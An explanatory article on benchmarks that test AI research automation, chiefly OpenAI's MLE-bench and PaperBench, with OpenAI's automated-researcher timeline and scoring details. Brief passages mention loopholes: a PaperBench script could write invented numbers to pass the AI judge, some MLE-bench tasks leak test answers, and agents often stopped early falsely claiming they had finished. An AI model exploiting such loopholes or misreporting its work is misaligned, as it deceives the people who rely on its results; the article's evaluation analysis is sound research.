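# Published tests of AI research automation from the companies that pursue it

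## Companies that both pursue and test automated AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI: writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and choosing what to try next. Several AI companies are pursuing it, and some also publish tests of how well current systems can do it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the clearest case. In October 2024 its researchers released MLE-bench, which tests AI systems on past data-science competitions, and in April 2025 they released PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. In October 2025 its leaders announced target dates for AI to do research work itself. OpenAI's researchers suggested that both tests could inform the safety policies by which OpenAI and its competitors decide how to handle more dangerous models.

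### The vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People can use the scores to compare AI systems only because the tasks and the rule stay the same. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) takes its 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 20 papers at a leading machine-learning conference.

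The tests evaluate agents, which are language models that act in steps, running code and using tools until they finish a task. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest train to Edinburgh next week can check several days on a booking site, reload any page that fails to load, and report a fare. A chatbot without tools can only explain how to search.

A scaffold is the program that prompts the model, gives it tools and decides what it does next. In the train example, the scaffold passes the text of each web page to the model, carries out the click the model asks for, and prompts the model to continue after an error when it might otherwise have given up. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta, defines an agent as a language model plus a scaffold. It uses a separate word, "harness", for the software that runs the scaffold, though many writers use the two words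 interchangeably. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds, and the share of its attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal ranged from 0.8% to 8.7%. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its known risks and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published one on 1 September 2026 that is more than 200 pages long.

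Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better successors, which then do the same. Toolmakers have long done something similar by using a lathe to cut parts for a more accurate one, but a machinist is involved in every round. Most of the worry about the AI version concerns how many rounds it could complete without human involvement.

### Engineering and research

Machine-learning engineering means making a model work on a given problem. Suppose a hospital provides 50,000 labelled X-rays and asks for a program that spots fractures, which it will judge by accuracy on X-rays that weren't used to train it. The hospital has already set the problem, the data and the measure of success. The engineer cleans the images, picks a type of model, trains it, finds out why the training crashed, and tries again.

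Research means deciding what to try and learning from the results. A team that wants its language model to stop losing track of what it has read in long documents may start with no dataset and no agreed way to measure the problem. It has to guess at a cause and design an experiment that would distinguish that cause from another. When the result is unclear, the team has to decide whether to continue or drop the idea.

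The published tests cover the engineering side much better. Chan and colleagues note that Kaggle supplies clear problem statements, tidy data and a metric, whereas in real AI development "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". PaperBench is more demanding, since the agent must read a paper, write all the code from scratch and run the experiments, but the question is already chosen and the answer already known. AIRS-Bench is a step closer to research. A person still picks the problem, and each of the 20 tasks comes with a dataset and a metric, but the agent gets no starting code and must devise its own method to try to beat the best published result. Agents succeeded on four tasks, using models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini that were no longer the strongest available when the paper came out in February 2026.

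The research group Epoch AI divides AI development more finely, into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about the company's internal use of agents, sorts the work that staff hand over to agents by these phases. MLE-bench mostly tests building and running, with some analysis. PaperBench covers the same phases at greater length, and AIRS-Bench adds design. None of the three tests the first phase, deciding which problem to work on. According to the same OpenAI post, the company's staff still set its research priorities.

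### The dates OpenAI set

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI made public its internal schedule for building an automated AI researcher, in a livestream with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described it as the company's first official timeline for AI research. The Information, writing about the announcement, called an automated AI researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. The livestream also covered a new corporate structure and some $1.4 trillion of commitments to data centres and the equipment in them.

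In a recording from OpenAI (2025), Pachocki said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, with the help of a large amount of computing power. By March 2028, it looked towards "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which Pachocki also called a "fully automated AI researcher".

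Altman described the goals more loosely, as an "intern-level AI research assistant" and then "a legitimate AI researcher". He called this "the core thrust of our research program". Pachocki warned that the dates could be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". An "automated AI researcher" is an AI that does the research. Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

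Press accounts tended to overstate the goal. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, told readers of the news site eWeek to expect an AI that conducts original scientific research "from start to finish". Pachocki's phrase is narrower, since a system can deliver a larger project on its own after a person has chosen the project. The difference between the two goals is the entire "decide" phase of the six-phase scheme.

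When they presented the dates, neither Altman nor Pachocki named a test or score that would show OpenAI had reached either goal. Altman came closest when an audience member asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He replied that the term had become overloaded. He said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would please everyone, which left OpenAI to define its own goal. In September 2026 the company reported that it had met the intern goal. It described the 2028 system as one that "can work under human supervision", a condition not included in Pachocki's description of it as "fully automated".

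OpenAI has given safety reasons for pursuing automated AI research as well as for monitoring it. During the livestream, Pachocki asked how such systems could help with alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 post that an automated researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but acknowledged that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with systems that stay aligned. In the livestream, Altman imagined a moment when the whole world would want the leading laboratories to study recursive self-improvement together before they entered that phase.

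### Who publishes tests and who reports results

Meta, like OpenAI, publishes tests of AI research automation. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), released in February 2025, introduced 13 open-ended AI research tasks and software for training agents on such tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for successful attempts. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually improved on the starting solutions by finding better settings for the training run. They did not come up with new hypotheses or algorithms, so they were doing engineering even on tasks that left room for research. Meta released AIRS-Bench a year later. It also builds its own agents, and in *AIRA₂* its researchers tested one on AIRS-Bench and a 30-task version of OpenAI's MLE-bench.

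Anthropic mostly reports results from internal tests that it does not release. The system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 lists two internal suites of AI research tasks, which include training a language model and writing a new kind of compiler, along with a survey of how staff use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, also draws on internal measures, as well as outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI development to be low because the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers and any speed-up of its own work was in line with existing trends. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, put their task definitions and scoring code online for anyone to run.

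Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is a borderline case. In it, the company released the harness it uses to automate alignment research so that others could build on it. The harness is software for doing a kind of AI research rather than a fixed test with a leaderboard.

Google DeepMind appears here mainly as a possible user of other people's tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for monitoring dangerous capabilities, has a category for machine-learning research and development. Both OpenAI teams said their scores could be used under that framework and under Anthropic's equivalent policy. Lupidi and colleagues compared AIRS-Bench with fourteen earlier benchmarks of AI research agents, of which two came from OpenAI and none from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

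### One score, two uses

One way to read a published test of AI research automation is as a warning. Chan and colleagues give the reasoning in the ethics statement of their MLE-bench paper. Agents that could improve their own training code might advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do. If models improved faster than people could understand the results, developers could build models capable of catastrophic harm before learning to secure and control them. The team released MLE-bench partly to increase transparency about "acceleration risks at research labs", and it judged that a model able to solve a large fraction of the tasks could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks as well. On this reading, a rising score is a reason to look harder at safeguards, and a low score is mildly reassuring.

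On the other reading, the test is a progress target, a score that developers try to raise. Meta's researchers openly take this view. Lupidi and colleagues introduced AIRS-Bench to speed up the progress of AI agents in science, and they hold that the advance of AI research agents "should be a benchmark-driven process", as they say progress in machine learning has largely been. They present the sixteen tasks on which agents fell short as room for improvement. Nathani and colleagues released MLGym to help others advance the research abilities of agents.

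The same test result can inform both safety precautions and further AI development. Suppose that an agent's medal rate on MLE-bench, the share of its attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal on Kaggle, doubles in six months. The company's safety staff may conclude that the automation of AI work is closer and that stricter precautions are due. The team that built the agent may conclude that its new search method works and plan the next one, which could raise the rate further.

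People who download a test need not share the purpose of those who wrote it. Both OpenAI teams seem to have expected outside developers to use their tests. Chan and colleagues set aside seven extra competitions on which developers could build their agents without tuning them to the 75 that are scored. Starace and colleagues released two extra papers for the same kind of practice and kept another set unpublished for OpenAI's internal use.

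## How MLE-bench scores machine-learning engineering

MLE-bench gives an agent a finished Kaggle competition and up to 24 hours to work on it. The agent wins a medal if its predictions would have earned one against the original human entrants. Kaggle competitions suit this purpose because each comes with a dataset, a scoring rule and a ranking of entrants. OpenAI's researchers still had to rebuild most of the competitions so that agents could attempt them offline, and their choices affect what a medal means.

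### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues began with a public catalogue of 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. Removing the community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, left 586. Engineers screened these by hand, with at least two checking each competition in the final set. They kept a competition only if winning a medal required skills that matter in machine learning today, the description was clear enough to work from, and they could compute the metric on their own machines. They also avoided datasets that people use widely outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, because a model would probably know them already. That left 75 competitions, which had offered about $1.9 million in prizes.

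The team sorted the 75 competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 Low competitions should take under two hours, the 38 Medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 High ones more than ten. Low tasks include identifying dog breeds in photographs, while High tasks include the Vesuvius Challenge, which asks entrants to find ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

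### Rebuilding the test data

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test answers secret even after the competition ends. In those cases, the team made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside a tenth of it and hiding the answers. The New York taxi fare competition has 55 million training examples but only 9,914 test examples. A tenth of the training data would have been far larger than the original test set, so the team set aside 9,914 examples instead. The Vesuvius Challenge has three training samples, and the team used one of them as the test set.

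Agents therefore have less training data than the people they are ranked against, but they can use methods invented after some of the competitions ran. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and they expect the scores to be comparable, especially on average. In *KompeteAI*, however, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) say that comparing scores on a re-split test set with Kaggle's original rankings introduces bias, and they built a smaller benchmark from recent competitions to avoid it.

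The benchmark's public code page also lists known problems with 11 of the rebuilt competitions. In four of them, the agent's files give away test answers. One of the four asks which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and its data include a field for the giver's username. Another task, on predicting interactions between atoms, lacks the structures of the test molecules. Chan and colleagues have put off the repairs until a second version, because changing the tasks now would invalidate scores that other developers have already submitted.

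### One attempt from start to finish

In one of the Low-complexity competitions, the task is to detect whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The original competition included 17,500 labelled photographs for training, and MLE-bench holds back about 3,300 of them as its test set. The agent starts in an isolated computing environment with the remaining photographs, a written description of the competition, common machine-learning software and a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most models.

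The agent is instructed to get the best score it can. It must train a model to make the predictions, and it may not label the test photographs itself or look at other people's solutions. A typical agent inspects the data, writes a training program and sets aside some labelled photographs to estimate how well its model works. It then runs the model on the test photographs and saves a CSV file, a table with one row per photograph giving the predicted probability that it shows a cactus. The agent can send this file to a checking program as often as it likes. The program confirms that the format is valid or returns an error, but never reveals the score.

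After the attempt ends, a grading program compares the file with the hidden answers. The metric here is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random cactus photograph a higher probability than a random photograph without one. The grading program then finds where that score would have placed on Kaggle's private leaderboard, the final ranking. The team chose this over the public leaderboard because entrants sometimes tune their submissions to the public one. Finally, it applies Kaggle's own medal rules, which depend on the number of teams:

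| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a field of 2,000 teams, the top 200 win at least a bronze and the top 14 win gold. In a field of 80, the top 32 win at least a bronze. The medal rate counts medals of any colour, and Chan and colleagues meant it to be hard to raise. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

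A near-perfect submission can fail to win a medal. In the cactus competition, 150 teams tied on a perfect AUC of 1.0. They make up more than the top 10% of the field, so even bronze requires a perfect score. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, a submission scoring 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the field but wins no medal. *MLE-World* also found that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. A basic version of an agent called AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts, against 5.9% for a rival method, but the rival's average position on the human leaderboards was 10.4 percentile points higher. An agent can earn medals with a few excellent results, while the average percentile also counts steady improvement on tasks where no agent gets near a medal.

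### How AIDE searches

AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), which the company Weco AI built for Kaggle-style problems, was the most successful of the three scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried. In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) treat machine-learning engineering as a search through possible programs. Each candidate solution *s* is a complete script, and an evaluator *h* gives it a single number, such as its accuracy on data not used in training. The goal is to find the script with the highest *h(s)*.

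The scaffold stores every script in a tree, where each new script branches off from the one it modifies. A fixed rule decides what happens next:

- If there are too few first drafts, the scaffold asks the language model for a new one written from scratch.
- If a script has crashed and hasn't used up its permitted number of repairs, the model receives the error log and tries to fix it.
- Otherwise, the scaffold takes the best working script and asks the model for one change, such as a different training method.

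Suppose the best of several cactus drafts scores 0.970 on the photographs the agent has set aside. The model adds mirrored copies of the training photographs, and the score rises to 0.985. It then tries a larger network, which scores 0.980. AIDE records that attempt but returns to the 0.985 script and prompts the model for a different change. Each step changes one thing, so the difference in scores shows the effect of that change. The prompt includes a summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which keeps it short. When time runs out, AIDE submits the script with the best score on the set-aside data.

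Weco's own tests gave more favorable results than MLE-bench did. Jiang and colleagues reported that AIDE beat an average of 51% of human entrants across 16 competitions on tabular data. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available when Weco announced AIDE would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions, and concluded that their selection of competitions was harder.

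### The 2024 results

OpenAI's researchers ran each setup at least three times on all 75 competitions. The percentages below are shares of all attempts, including those that produced no usable file.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
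| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o produced valid submissions about as often with OpenHands as with AIDE, but won half as many medals. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that let the model choose its own actions. Agents using them often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model until time ran out or it had tried 500 scripts. MLAB also had trouble with long files, which filled the model's context window. With all three scaffolds, agents ran commands that exhausted memory or disk space and ended the run.

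The scaffold mattered in these results partly because the models dated from 2024. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that with the strongest models they tried, one plain coding session did at least as well as four elaborate scaffolds.

The top setup, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. It averaged seven gold medals per pass through the 75 competitions, and Kaggle requires five golds for the title of Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues warn against reading too much into that comparison, because some of the benchmark's competitions never awarded medals and the agents had newer tools than many human entrants.

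### More hardware, time and attempts

The team then gave GPT-4o with AIDE different amounts of computing power. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with the standard single GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no sign that the agent had tried to use the second GPU. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent could gain by planning around extra hardware.

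Extra time helped somewhat more. When the team raised the limit from 24 to 100 hours and let AIDE try up to 5,000 scripts instead of 500, GPT-4o's medal rate rose to 11.8%. Most of the medals came in the first few hours, and the rest came slowly after that. The total sometimes fell because AIDE switched to a script that scored better on its own data but worse on the hidden test.

The largest gains came from repeated attempts. Chan and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition wins a medal. They estimate it from a larger set of completed runs:

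pass@k = the average over all competitions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of runs at a competition, *c* is the number that won a medal, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that none of *k* runs picked at random won a medal.

If 4 of 16 runs at a competition win medals, the other 12 fail, so pass@1 is 25%. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 runs, and 495 of them include only failed runs. That is about 4%, so pass@8 is about 96%.

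Averaged over the 75 competitions, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If it had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won a medal about 77% of the time. The actual rate was much lower because the medals were concentrated in a minority of competitions. Where no run won a medal, *c* is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

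Pass@k also counts a success if any attempt succeeds, which assumes that someone could identify the successful one. Chan and colleagues defend this in their conference slides, arguing that a developer with an automatic metric can run many attempts and keep the best. But an agent in MLE-bench never sees its test score and has to rely on its own estimate. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the effect of this on a set of 29 MLE-bench competitions. When a strong agent made several independent attempts and submitted the one it rated highest, its average leaderboard position was 6.8 percentile points lower than if it had submitted the one that was actually best.

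### Checks for contamination

Every competition in MLE-bench is public, and so are many winning solutions. A model may have been trained on them, and it could then score well on these 75 tasks without being equally good at new ones. In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that a base version of GPT-4, when given the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's famous Titanic competition, could reproduce several more from memory.

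The MLE-bench team first measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to tokens in text it has seen before. The team averaged these probabilities over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, where winners typically explain their methods. They found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's scores. However, the most discussed competitions could also be the hardest to win, which might hide a real benefit from familiarity.

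The team also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The published example of a rewritten description, for a chemistry competition, omits the name, hosts and scientific background but keeps the original file names and the unusual column heading "scalar_coupling_constant". A model that had studied the winning solutions might still recognise the competition.

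To check for outright copying, the researchers used Dolos, a program that detects plagiarism in code. It ignores variable names, breaks each file into short overlapping sequences and measures how many of them two files share. They compared each medal-winning submission with up to 50 top notebooks from the same competition, and none passed the 60% similarity that would have triggered a review. They also had a smaller OpenAI model read the agents' logs for rule-breaking. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but people checked the flags and found that all were false alarms.

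Brilliantov and colleagues point out that the default Dolos score can understate copying when one file is much shorter than the other, because it divides the shared code by all the code in both files. If an agent's script has 100 sequences, all copied from a notebook of 1,000, the two files share 100 sequences out of a combined 1,000, so the similarity is only 10%. The researchers instead measured how much of the smaller file appears in the larger one, which would be 100% here. They compared solutions by their own agent, running on 2026 models, with 1,350 human solutions and flagged none of the 924,750 pairs.

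That result makes it unlikely that copied code explains the agent's scores. But neither version of the check can detect an agent that remembers the winning strategy and writes new code to carry it out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and make no guarantees about models released after GPT-4o. They did not run the familiarity test or the rewritten descriptions on o1-preview, their highest scorer. The models they tested won medals mostly in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 and struggled with later ones. They note that the later competitions are often harder, but memorised solutions would produce the same pattern.

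A solution can also reach an agent while it works or through its scaffold. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, call this data leakage and distinguish it from contamination in a model's training. An agent with web search might find the winner's write-up. Developers can also build a library of lessons from other Kaggle competitions, and MLE-bench has no standard for which competitions they may use. Excluding the test competition by name may not prevent leakage. In one pair of mathematics competitions that Jin and colleagues examined, a top entry in the second reused code from the winner of the first.

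### Costs and limits

One pass through the benchmark takes up to 24 hours for each of 75 competitions, or up to 1,800 GPU hours, and the recommended three passes take up to 5,400. In a single pass, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The full dataset is 3.3 terabytes and takes about two days to download and prepare. Because of these demands, researchers rarely run more than three passes, and Brilliantov and colleagues note that the published gap between two agents can be smaller than the variation between runs of the same agent.

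Chan and colleagues suggest that people on a tighter budget use only the 22 Low competitions, a subset called MLE-bench Lite, which needs 158 gigabytes of data and 528 GPU hours per pass. The Lite score is not a substitute for the full one, since o1-preview's medal rate was about twice as high on the Low competitions as on all 75. OpenAI's system cards have used a different subset, of 30 competitions. The UK government's version of MLE-bench has skipped two of the 22 Lite competitions since February 2026 because their data are no longer available.

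Chan and colleagues concede that Kaggle's tidy problems are unlike most AI research, but argue that the benchmark still covers much of the work, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. On the tasks closest to what AI companies do, o1-preview won medals in 33% of attempts at competitions that involved training a language model, but in none at those that involved adapting an existing large one. The team expects older competitions to get easier as methods improve, so the difficulty labels may need updating. In the paper's ethics statement, they call for more tests that resemble the daily work of researchers who train large language models.

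## How PaperBench scores the replication of research

PaperBench requires rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch, which would take a human expert at least several days. A replication is harder to score than a Kaggle entry, which is judged on one metric, because a paper can report dozens of results and there may be several reasonable ways to program each experiment. Starace and colleagues therefore split each paper into a long list of small requirements and had a language model check them one by one.

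### Twenty papers to rebuild

The papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose organisers had selected them for special presentation. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and language models. The team used GPT-4o to screen out unsuitable papers, such as pure theory, experiments too large for one machine, studies that needed new data from human participants, and work that depended on closed models like GPT-4. It then asked 42 papers' authors for help, and 20 agreed. The screening made the test practical for outsiders to run, but it also excluded training spread over many machines, which is how companies like OpenAI build their main models.

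The agent works on a computer with a single GPU. It has the paper, an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors, a web browser and $1,000 of credit for experiments that need OpenAI's models. It never sees the rubric, which lists the requirements the judge will grade it on, so it has to infer from the paper what matters.

The agent may search the web, but it may not use the paper's original code or anyone else's replication. Each paper has a blacklist of sites. A program searches the agent's logs for those addresses, and people review the matches. They found 10 violations across 646 runs and set those scores to zero.

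### Write, rerun, grade

The agent must produce a repository, a folder with all the code needed to redo the experiments, including a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything. When the agent stops, OpenAI's software copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script there. Code that depends on something the agent installed by hand will fail. The rerun also separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. OpenAI allowed each script 12 hours, but the average script finished in 5.5 minutes, so most agents had probably automated only a small part of the experiments.

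A judge then marks each requirement as pass or fail. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method helps an image classifier recognise blurred photographs. Its rubric would contain three types of requirement:

- Code Development: does the source code appear to implement something correctly, such as the formula for the new training method?
- Execution: did something happen during the rerun, such as the script testing the old and new classifiers on blurred photographs and recording their accuracy?
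- Result Match: does the outcome agree with the paper, for example by showing the new classifier ahead by about the published margin?

The aim is to match a paper's results, but Starace and colleagues also grade the code and its execution so that agents earn credit for partial work. Of the 8,316 requirements in the 20 rubrics, 4,076 concern execution, 3,674 concern code and only 566 concern results.

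When the judge grades a result, it sees the script, the log of the rerun and the files the rerun created, but not the source code. A script that wrote invented numbers into a new file during the rerun could therefore pass. The judge reads the code when it grades execution, which gives it some chance of catching the fabrication. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet rule out loopholes.

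### Working out a score

Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for reproducing the whole paper, the branches for the main parts of the work and the leaves for the individual requirements. Every item has a weight, which reflects its importance compared with the other items under the same parent, and not its difficulty. A leaf scores 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not. The score of any parent is the weighted average of its children's scores:

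parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here *s* is a child's score and *w* its weight. An invented rubric for the blurred-photograph paper might have two branches, one for the method (weight 2) and one for the comparison between classifiers (weight 3):

| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The training formula is correct | Code Development | 3 | 1 |
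| Method | The training settings match the paper | Code Development | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison | The code can test both classifiers | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The script runs the test and records the accuracy | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The new classifier wins by about the published margin | Result Match | 2 | 0 |

The method branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. The comparison branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5. The weighted average at the root is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6, so the replication score is 60%. The agent gets this score even though running the code did not reproduce the paper's central finding.

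An agent's overall result is the average of its replication scores across the 20 papers. Each paper counts equally, even though the shortest rubric has 69 requirements and the longest has 1,963, almost a quarter of the total.

### Writing 8,316 requirements

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors, working under a formal agreement, then checked it, often over several rounds. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Published papers leave out details that a replicator needs, so the team put the author's answers to its questions in the addendum.

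Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval. The writer has to understand the paper deeply, because an inaccurate requirement would penalise correct work. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard. They also tried language models, including o1, which explained papers well but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. The models' long drafts were also hard to check and correct.

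By 2026, other developers had automated more of this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a collection of replication tasks with automatically generated rubrics and reports that the grades agree with human assessments of replication quality.

### The AI judge

Grading one attempt by hand could also take an expert tens of hours, so the team built a judge on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the clarifications, some neighbouring requirements and the relevant files. If the repository is too long to read in full, the model ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the submission with that description, and judges whether the requirement is met.

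Grading one submission this way costs about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human grader would cost $1,200, for 12 hours at $100 an hour. In an early experiment, they merged the lower branches of one rubric so that the judge made fewer decisions. This cut the cost to a tenth with only a slight loss of accuracy, but the method did badly in other cases.

To find out how often the judge is right, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the decisions. They report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed, and recall is the share of the humans' passes that the judge found:

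F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, where random guessing scores 0.49 and a perfect judge would score 1. A judge built on the larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

The o3-mini judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one requirement in six. Evenly spread errors push scores towards 50%. For example, if a submission truly met 80 of 400 equally weighted requirements, or 20%, a judge that was wrong 17% of the time in both directions would pass about 66 of those 80 and 54 of the other 320, for a score of 30%. The same judge would give a submission that deserved 80% only 70%.

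The real judge's errors cannot be spread so evenly, because three models scored below 5%. A near-empty submission is presumably easy to mark as failing. Long, plausible programs with a subtle mistake are harder, and the judge is least accurate on code. Its F1 score was 0.72 on Code Development requirements, compared with 0.82 on Execution and 0.94 on Result Match. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve over time, and they left it to others to test judges with submissions designed to fool them.

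### The 2025 results

OpenAI's researchers ran most models three times on each paper, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Their basic scaffold, BasicAgent, lets the model use its tools until it ends the attempt. The table gives the overall replication score and the average score on each type of requirement.

| Model and scaffold | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
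| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

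The models earned almost all their credit for writing code. The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met about a third of the code requirements by weight but matched almost none of the published results.

Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. The researchers then built IterativeAgent, a scaffold that removes the option to stop and prompts the model to take only the next step each time. This nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, putting o1 ahead. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 with a version that only prevented early stopping.

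The scores also varied a lot between runs. On a paper about a statistical method called sequential neural score estimation, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three runs. The team advises running the test several times.

### Human experts and the one-hour plateau

For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Each chose papers they felt confident about. Three people independently attempted each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

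On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts by human experts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it uses the best of three people's attempts but the average of o1's runs. The experts' best attempts scored 72.4% on code, but only 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on matching results.

The researchers also graded snapshots of the work over time. At first o1 was ahead, perhaps because the humans were still reading. Its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about 24 hours. Across all 20 papers, extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it.

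Because of this plateau, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), a study of a method for organising knowledge from papers, stopped the two OpenAI scaffolds after one hour to save money. That was reasonable for models like o1, but it would understate the performance of a newer agent that keeps improving its work overnight.

### The cheaper version

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400. Attempting all 20 papers would cost $8,000 and grading them about $1,300, so three full passes would cost roughly $28,000. The team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which omits the rerun and grades only the Code Development requirements. It needs no GPU, costs about $10 a paper to grade, and should halve the cost of running the agent.

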